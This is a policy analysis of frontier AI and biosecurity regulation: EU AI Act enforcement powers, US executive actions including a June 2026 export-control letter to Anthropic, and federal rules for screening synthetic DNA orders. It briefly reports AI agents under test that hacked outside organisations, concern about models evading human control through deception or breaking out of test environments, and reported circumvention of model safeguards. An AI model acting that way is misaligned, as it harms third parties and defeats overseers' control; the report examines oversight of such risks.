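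Article 55 still applies to Meta, even though it refused to sign the Code. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that its own method of meeting the same duties is adequate, rather than relying on the Code. Signatories also benefit because the Commission has said it will mainly check whether they follow the Code, and the Act requires it to consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

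But signing the Code does not prove compliance. The Digital Omnibus says that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so the Commission need not assume that a signatory has obeyed the law. Formal European technical standards would create that presumption once the EU publishes them. Until then, a signatory that follows the Code closely is in a good position, but the Commission could still find that it had broken Article 55.

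### What the Commission can do

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It can also fine a developer for refusing a request for information. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

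The European Commission's inspection powers may matter more than its fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says the Commission can require a developer to give it access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can send in independent experts and make the company turn off logging so that it can't see what they test. METR wants much of this access for its own future investigations. A company could not limit a Commission evaluation the way OpenAI limited the outside investigators after the July attack.

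If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. In an emergency, the July regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before finishing an investigation, based on an apparent violation and a risk of serious damage. In ordinary cases, the developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it.

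It is doubtful whether the AI Office has enough people to do this work. The unit that evaluates models has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Under its guidance, the Commission's first choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues". That may be sensible while companies cooperate, but it also suits an office that could not run many contested investigations at once.

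### The first requests, and the dispute over testing

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests had not gone to every developer because the Commission was already in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

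She did not name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Virkkunen has said the requests cover, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The EU has used its power to request information, but by early December it does not appear to have fined anyone or ordered a change to a model.

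Lawyers quoted in the coverage say that the Commission has no authority over testing because of the Act's research exemption. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The research model in the July attack fits that description well, since OpenAI never intended to release it.

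The Commission has a better case on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. It can also point out that Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development", a word that would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. That argument works best for a model the company later sells. A company might also use an unreleased model in its own business. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk, but using a model in the business is different from testing it.

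If a case reached court, the Commission would probably win on GPT-5.6 Sol and lose on the research model. Its inspectors might then be unable to demand the model they most need to examine. California's law, by contrast, expressly covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, although its regulator is much weaker.

### Cost, vagueness and foreign companies

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked the Commission to delay the Act's main obligations for two years because they worried about cost and unclear rules. Cost is a weaker objection to the systemic-risk rules than to the Act as a whole, because few companies train models large enough to fall under them and the leading ones already test for these dangers. But Europe has no equivalent of California's revenue test, so a start-up with a big computing budget and few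 customers could face all the duties. Its best chance of avoiding them would be to show that its model is less capable than the computation suggests.

Companies and safety advocates both complain about vagueness. Companies cannot be sure what "adequate" cybersecurity means until the Commission rejects a company's measures, while safety advocates can object that each developer decides which risks are acceptable. The Code addresses the first complaint reasonably well, at least for companies that sign it, but only partly addresses the second. The AI Office can challenge a lax threshold, but outsiders will not know how strict the office is until it challenges one.

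Most of the developers affected are American, and the Trump administration has often attacked European regulation of American technology companies. The EU replies that its rules apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based, much as foreign carmakers must meet European safety standards. The French developer Mistral has to comply too. This seems a fair answer for models on sale in Europe, but it is less convincing for an experiment in California that would affect Europe only if something went wrong. A company that dislikes the rules can also keep its newest model out of Europe while developing it elsewhere.

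### The United Kingdom, South Korea and China

Britain has much expertise in testing frontier models but appears to have no law requiring developers to let their models be tested. In early 2025 the government repeated a promise of "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems", but no such law seems to have followed. AISI tests models by agreement with the companies, and the government's code of practice on AI cybersecurity is voluntary.

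South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of their largest AI systems, to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to report the results to the science ministry. A government decree sets the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's, and adds further conditions. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The safety duties are general and do not single out loss of control or biological weapons. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

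China's binding rules mainly address matters other than loss of control and biological misuse. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies whose public chatbots could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, mainly out of concern about what the chatbots tell the public. The measures exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so an accident like OpenAI's in a Chinese laboratory would probably fall outside them. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for better monitoring of AI risks, but in general terms. Official guidance addresses the two dangers much more directly. The second version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, issued in September 2025 under the direction of the country's internet regulator,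 warns about AI escaping human control and about people using it to obtain knowledge of biological weapons, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

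## What can a US president do without Congress?

A president can act much faster than a legislature. On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released three days earlier. By midnight Anthropic had switched both off for all users worldwide. Yet President Trump's general policy on such models, which he had signed ten days before the letter, is voluntary for developers.

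The letter had force because Commerce officials based it on a statute. A president has very little power to give private companies orders without one. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to head off a strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because no act of Congress authorised the seizure. To compel an AI developer, a president therefore has to find an existing law that fits, and Congress wrote most of the laws that might apply long before frontier models existed.

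### Powers that need no emergency

The president's simplest power is to direct federal agencies, for example by telling them what to study or which crimes to prosecute first. These directions can affect companies only through powers the agencies already have.

A president can also set conditions on what the government buys. In July 2025 the administration decided that the frontier models it buys must reflect "objective truth", according to Skadden (2025), a law firm. A later president could demand safety tests in the same way. Presidents have also put conditions on grants to encourage the screening of DNA orders and, in the December 2025 order, to discourage state AI laws.

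A company that rejects a purchasing condition normally loses only the sale, but the government can also penalize it. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. Courts have limited what conditions a president can set. They blocked President Biden's vaccine requirement for federal contractors, largely because they doubted that a law about efficient purchasing gave him that power.

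The Defense Production Act of 1950 reaches even companies that sell nothing to the government. Section 705 lets the president demand information, including by subpoena, to assess whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. The act also lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate scarce materials and facilities. Both powers expire unless Congress renews them, and its 2018 renewal ran to September 2025.

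### The 2023 order and what ended with it

Biden used section 705 as the basis for the only general requirement the federal government has ever placed on AI developers to report their training runs. The requirement was part of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which he issued on October 30, 2023. The order's definition of a dangerous model included models that could make it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons and models that could evade human control through deception.

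A company that was training such a model above the compute threshold, or planned to, had to tell the government:

- what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured;
- how the model had performed in safety tests, including tests related to biological weapons and self-replication.

Anyone with a computing cluster theoretically capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach the order's model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days. The order did not require models to pass any test, and developers could continue after reporting without waiting for a response.

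In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had also proposed making cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. It had finished neither rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as the legal publisher Mondaq notes. The revocation ended companies' duty to tell the government about training runs, weights, test results and clusters, and removed the instruction behind the cloud proposal.

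There was little opportunity to test the order before it was revoked. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI confirmed was above 10²⁶ operations, came out the following month. Republican critics had argued that Congress passed the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies, and that Biden was stretching it to supervise software. That objection had some merit, especially against permanent quarterly reports, but no court ruled on it while the order was in effect.

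### Testing by agreement

The government's testing body survived the revocation because it did not depend on the reporting duties. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported on May 5, 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements. It described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

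CAISI cannot make a company hand over a model. If a developer declines, CAISI gets no early access, and the developer can release the model anyway. CAISI can test an open model without permission, but only once its weights are public and anyone can download them. It did this in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign an order setting up a more formal system on May 21, then called off the event. The law firm Jones Walker attributes the cancellation to last-minute phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump told reporters he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of" America's lead, PBS reported. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, point out that the order had already disclaimed any mandatory authority. Trump signed a revised version in private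 on June 2. It cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

That order, Executive Order 14409, is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and it works in three steps. First, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Second, a developer can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies and, if it does, can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Third, the developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, so that hospitals, banks and utilities can find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

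The order's mandatory parts apply to federal agencies, which had to improve their own defences and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Companies have no duties under the order, and one clause states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for a new model. The White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) argues that the classified benchmarks and government-managed review period form a substantial system that officials could use for other purposes.

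Officials presented the resulting framework to companies on August 4 and decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only companies that might take part would know the details. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. It leaves out open models, which is strange because a developer can withdraw or repair a closed model after release but can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

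CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on September 10. Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing a hacking test would help attackers and companies that want to train their models to pass it. It's harder to see why the public can't know which models the government reviews, or whether any have done badly. According to Roll Call, Representative Lori Trahan has argued for having the Commerce Department test models "out in the open", instead of leaving the work "buried inside the national security apparatus".

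The order does much less about loss of control and biological misuse than about ordinary cybersecurity. Its threshold is based on hacking ability, so being able to guide someone through making a virus would not qualify a model. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes the August framework as a test of hacking ability, although "national security risks" might be broad enough to include biology. The system also starts only when a company is preparing to share a model, so OpenAI could have complied fully without telling the government anything about the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

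On September 29, after meeting Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that addresses loss of control more directly (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give staff the authority to prevent hacking, accept independent audits and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The same day, he signed an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents (Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*) but changes nothing about safety.

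### The letter to Anthropic

Companies had reason to wonder how voluntary the new system was. On April 30, before there was any order, the administration had blocked Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The June 12 letter followed. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the framework was "truly voluntary" as an open question.

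The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig. On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert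 records that Commerce withdrew the whole directive on June 30.

Commerce relied on two export-control provisions. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence because foreign military intelligence might get hold of a product. Mayer Brown finds both uses novel. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that the department lacks that power now. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreigners.

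The government's best argument is that the danger was real. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. That would justify keeping the models from those services, but it hardly justifies barring Canadian paralegals from using them. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Because the department withdrew the directive so soon, a court may never rule on that claim.

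| Measure | What is mandatory, and for whom | If a company declines |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Reports from developers above the compute threshold and owners of very large clusters | A fine or up to a year in prison for wilful refusal |
| CAISI testing agreements | Nothing for a company that has not signed | No early testing and no penalty |
| Order 14409 and the August 2026 framework | Cyber defence and testing work for federal agencies, nothing for developers | No penalty under the order |
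| Export-control letter (June 12 to 30, 2026) | A licence before Anthropic could give foreigners access to two models | Fines, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations |
| Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Nothing | No penalty |

### What an emergency declaration unlocks

Declaring a national emergency gives the president no general power to do what the emergency seems to need. It switches on particular powers that Congress has left in other statutes, more than a hundred of them, for use in an emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out the procedure:

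1. The president declares the emergency, sends the declaration to Congress and publishes it. The act does not define an emergency, and Congress does not vote beforehand.
2. The president names the statutes he intends to use. Only the powers in those statutes become available, with whatever conditions Congress attached to them.
3. Agencies use the powers, for example by writing regulations or freezing property.
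4. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

Presidents usually renew national emergencies. *The Captured Exception*, a critical essay by harmoniousdiscourse on the Anthropic letter, cites Congressional Research Service figures for the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute presidents use most often. By autumn 2025, presidents had declared 77 emergencies under it, and 46 were still in force. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979.

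Congress can end an emergency by passing a joint resolution. The rules protect the resolution from delay in committee and from the Senate's 60-vote requirement, so a simple majority of each chamber can pass it, but the president can veto it. Congress had originally reserved the power to end emergencies without the president's approval, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision made that kind of veto by Congress unconstitutional. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two thirds needed. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in 2023 with President Biden's signature.

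House leaders can also avoid a vote. In March 2025, they got around the deadline for considering a challenge to Trump's tariff emergencies by passing a rule that stopped the remaining days of the session from counting as calendar days.

### Could a president stop a training run?

If an American company is training a model in an American data centre, a president probably couldn't halt the training for long without Congress. The obvious statute to try is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president investigate, regulate or block transactions and property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. But the threat must come wholly or largely from outside the United States, and the threat from a badly supervised model in California may not meet that requirement.

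An administration could cite a foreign connection to justify using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) against American AI developers. Funds from the Persian Gulf have invested in leading developers, and the act covers "any interest" that a foreigner has in property. Officials could also say they feared that a foreign government would steal a model's weights. These arguments might support limits on foreign investors or cloud customers, and Biden's proposal on cloud companies relied on an existing cyber emergency. Using them to stop Americans from training a model would be a much bigger step.

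Courts have limited how presidents can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). In 2020, federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under the act, partly because it protects the exchange of informational materials. An AI developer could make the same argument about a model's output, though less easily about its training. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the act's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Judges who read "regulate" that narrowly would be unlikely to find a power over domestic AI research in the same law.

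Another emergency statute, section 706 of the Communications Act, lets a president close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. That might cut off a data centre from the outside world, but a training run can continue inside. The Defense Production Act is more promising because the president could order a cloud company to give a military project priority on its chips, making existing users wait. But the president would have to show that national defence required the chips, even though the real aim would be to keep them from being used. A developer that owned its data centre would surely challenge that in court.

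Export controls might slow a training run without the president declaring an emergency. If the Commerce Department could treat an unfinished model as controlled technology, a developer would need licences for its foreign researchers to work on it. Many of the best researchers are not American citizens. The developer could still continue with the staff still allowed to work on the model.

A president has more practical power than this suggests. Anthropic obeyed a legally doubtful letter within hours, and most companies would do the same, at least at first, because defying the government risks prosecution and lost contracts. So a president who believed a training run was about to go badly wrong could quite possibly stop it for a week or two, but would need a law to keep it stopped.

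### Fast, but easy to undo

Speed is the best reason for leaving some of these decisions to the executive. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released its models, while an agency rule usually takes months, as does a bill, if it passes at all. The NSA can also raise or lower its threshold as models improve, without waiting for Congress to amend a statute.

Acting quickly also made the mistakes larger. Commerce shut off two products worldwide over a fault that it resolved, or stopped worrying about, within 18 days. It never published a standard that Anthropic could have met in advance or that other developers could use. *The Captured Exception* objects that competitors with comparable models faced no restrictions, and that export law exempts such decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A challenger has to argue that Commerce violated the export statute itself or the Constitution.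 Mayer Brown suggests a better approach, in which Commerce would publish the technical features that make a model subject to control. This would treat companies alike and might survive in court, though it would still govern only exports.

Executive action is also easy to undo. Biden's reporting duties lasted less than 15 months, and a few phone calls were enough to delay Trump's much weaker order. Developers plan models and data centres years ahead, so they have little reason to build expensive safety systems around a requirement that the next president may revoke.

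In September, Trump wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", Roll Call reported. He is partly right about criminal law, and his June order tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent chose the target and nobody at the company knew. Prosecutors also act only after the damage is done. The administration has shown that it can restrict who uses a finished model, unless a court blocks the restriction, but it has no rule that would have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the agents it was testing in July. A president could restore something like the 2023 reporting duty by signing an order, so long as Congress keeps section 705 in force. The government would then at least know which models companies are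 training.

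## How do governments control the synthetic DNA a biological attacker would need?

The Trump administration has imposed stricter rules on people who buy synthetic DNA than on companies that develop AI. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy called NSTM-6, which will require laboratories that receive federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The policy doesn't regulate AI models, but it may do more to prevent biological misuse than the government's voluntary system for testing them.

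A design for a virus or toxin, whether it comes from an AI model or a scientific paper, is a string of letters representing nucleotides, the chemical units that make up DNA and RNA. It cannot harm anyone until somebody turns it into physical material. Many laboratories order DNA online from specialist companies, and some make it themselves with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer. The scientists who used AI to write new virus genomes had to make the DNA before they could find out which ones worked.

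An order for synthetic DNA is a good place to intervene. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that researchers still see synthesis as the main chokepoint for stopping misuse, although AI is now involved in nearly every other stage of making a weapon. There are far fewer DNA suppliers than people with access to a chatbot. Screening orders also works whether the customer used a model with strong safeguards, an open model with none, or no AI.

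### Checking the sequence and the customer

Synthesis screening usually starts with software that compares the DNA sequence a customer orders with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Specialists call a worrying match a "sequence of concern". A match alone is weak evidence of bad intent, because developers of vaccines and diagnostic tests need some of the same material.

The supplier therefore checks the customer too. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, recent standards agree that a supplier should verify every customer's identity, but needs to look into the customer's legitimacy and purpose only when the order includes a sequence of concern. A reviewer might confirm, for example, that the buyer works at the laboratory named on the order and that the laboratory studies the relevant pathogen. If the answers don't make sense,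 the supplier should refuse the order and, where appropriate, report it to the authorities. Suppliers also keep records so that investigators can trace who bought what.

AI-designed sequences can be harder for screening software to recognise, which makes checking the customer more important. Customer checks are also less developed than sequence checks. Edward You, who represented the FBI when the government wrote its first screening guidance, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that officials listed dangerous sequences but did much less work on customers' intentions.

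### Twenty years of mostly voluntary checks

In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook, in New York, reported that they had made working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from a live virus. Four years later, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome, which has about 185,000 letters. The reporter had asked scientists how to keep the fragment as harmless as possible, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). But the story showed that many suppliers did not always screen their orders.

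Five leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on a common screening method. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023 to cover RNA and benchtop synthesizers, which a notice in the Federal Register (2023) described as increasingly common in laboratories.

Biden's 2023 order on AI led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to issue its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in 2024. The framework set the first general funding condition, under which anyone with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that followed it. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers would screen sequences of 200 or more nucleotides from April 26, 2025, and of 50 or more from October 13, 2026. The system relied mainly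 on suppliers vouching for themselves. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* includes a list that laboratories could consult of companies that had attested to following the framework.

Trump's revocation of the 2023 order made the framework's status uncertain. On May 5, 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to start, he signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. It gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy 90 days to revise or replace the framework and add ways to enforce it. The order was also meant to extend screening to research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated 25% of human pathogen research in the United States.

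The deadline passed in August 2025 with no new framework, and NSTM-6 came out 15 months late. A year after the deadline, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that the administration had cut a biosecurity team of about 30 people and that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. A White House official responded that the administration was strengthening Biden's policy, which the official called limited.

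### What NSTM-6 changes

Under NSTM-6, anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from "Adherent Suppliers". The health department will publish the list of suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. To qualify, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides using software or a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers and keep records for at least eight years. NSTM-6 would cover *The Guardian*'s fragment, which would have been too short for the first stage of the 2024 framework.

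| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who vouches for the screening | Mainly the supplier | NIST, which sets standards and tests screeners |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Checks on buyers, and manufacturers should build in screening | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline use |
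| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |

The outside testing is probably the most useful change, because untested screening may look thorough and still miss dangerous orders. In June 2025, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) recommended that federally funded laboratories buy only from suppliers that had passed a third-party assessment. NSTM-6 adopts much the same idea, and NIST will also run mock attacks on both screeners and suppliers.

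According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, violating the policy can mean immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for federal money, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to federal payments under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. A large research university may receive hundreds of millions of dollars a year in federal grants, so it has far more to lose than a large AI developer that risks a $1 million fine in California.

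The rules take effect in stages over 340 days and will be in full force in October 2027. It is uncertain whether NIST will be ready, because the policy makes its duties to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screeners "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that the money will arrive in time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*.

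Two other biosecurity experts quoted there see gaps in the policy. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about benchtop machines that laboratories already own, because NSTM-6 covers only new ones and encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the rest. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objects that sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides escape screening, so a determined attacker might get the DNA they need through many small orders. The second stage of the 2024 framework would have required suppliers to look for sets of short sequences that could be joined into a dangerous one. Epstein and colleagues note that buying short pieces is only the first step in a complicated process, so this gap would mostly help someone who already has considerable skill.

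### One order from two laboratories

Suppose that in November 2027 a university laboratory working on a vaccine wants a 900-letter piece of a gene from a dangerous bacterium. The National Institutes of Health, a federal agency, pays for the research, so the laboratory must first choose a company from the list of Adherent Suppliers. The company verifies the customer and sends the sequence to its screener, which flags a match and reports it to federal authorities such as the FBI.

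Someone at the company then asks what the DNA is for. The researcher explains the project, and the university's biosafety office confirms it. The company fills the order and keeps the record until at least November 2035. If the explanation had not satisfied the company, it would have had to report that as well. If the researcher had instead bought the DNA from an unlisted supplier, the whole university could have lost federal funding.

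Under NSTM-6, a start-up with only private investors can buy the same 900 letters of DNA from anyone. It may well choose a large supplier that screens all its customers, and the order will then go through much the same checks. But the policy doesn't require suppliers to screen private customers, and a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. If the start-up's supplier doesn't check, neither company has broken the policy, but the FBI won't hear about the order and there may be no record to consult later.

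Other laws still apply to the start-up. Federal rules on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins control some genetic material directly, export law covers certain shipments abroad, and making the smallpox virus without permission is a serious crime. But these laws cover a narrower range of material and don't impose a general duty to screen orders. NSTM-6 would barely affect an attacker who already avoids universities and federal grants, unless his supplier had decided to screen every customer.

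### The bills for the rest of the market

Congress could close this gap by making suppliers responsible for screening, whoever their customers are. Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on January 29, 2026. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The bill would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and it would direct federal agencies to set up a national framework, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

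The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. The House numbers bills in order of introduction, so this one came after the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which dates from July 23. The Senate bill has therefore had at least five months longer to gather support. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sees strengths in both the House and Senate bills and wants their sponsors to merge them.

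NTI's proposed compromise would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines that sells to American or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screeners, including on AI-designed sequences. NTI hopes the merged bill will pass early in the next Congress, which means accepting that neither current bill will pass before both lapse on January 3.

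A statute would also last longer than NSTM-6, which the next president could rewrite. Suppliers have already seen one framework stall when a new president took office. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that such policy changes could weaken the incentive to invest in screening.

Support for a screening law is unusually broad. On June 3, 2026, AI and biotechnology leaders published an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, asking legislators to require screening of synthetic DNA and RNA and of the equipment that makes them. The letter called for a single national standard and for action in the current legislative session. The chief executives of major AI laboratories signed it. According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the signatories also included life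 scientists, national security experts and former White House officials.

AI executives give up little by signing, because the duties would fall on another industry. Support from DNA companies means more, because they would have to do the screening. Mehta and Hopkins name Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, among those that have endorsed screening bills. Companies that already screen have a commercial motive to support a law, since it would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks. That motive is a reason to look closely at rules they help write, though they may still be right about security.

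Some states are considering their own laws before Congress has acted. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements within the state, and New York also has a bill. The objection to a patchwork of state laws is stronger for synthetic DNA than for frontier AI, because a buyer who meets a strict supplier in one state can order from another.

### Cost and false alarms

Software can compare sequences cheaply, but people have to investigate the matches. Epstein and colleagues write that this human review was already expensive in the late 2000s, when falling DNA prices left suppliers with less revenue to pay for it. In 2009, two of the largest suppliers proposed replacing human review with an automatic check against a list of dangerous sequences, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Other companies and experts criticised the proposal, and the two suppliers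 withdrew it within months.

Suppliers pay for screening that benefits everyone. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* argues that this can discourage even companies that see the value of screening, which is the usual economic case for making a safeguard compulsory. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an analysis for Britain that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such figure is rough at best, because it depends on guesses about how likely an attack is and how often screening would prevent it. ARI's stronger argument is that free, open-source screening tools limit the cost for small companies.

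Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge that compliance could still favour large companies. They propose publishing clear standards and encouraging independent screening services, so that small suppliers can buy the checks instead of building their own systems. Esvelt expects NSTM-6 to create a great deal of work for university biosafety staff.

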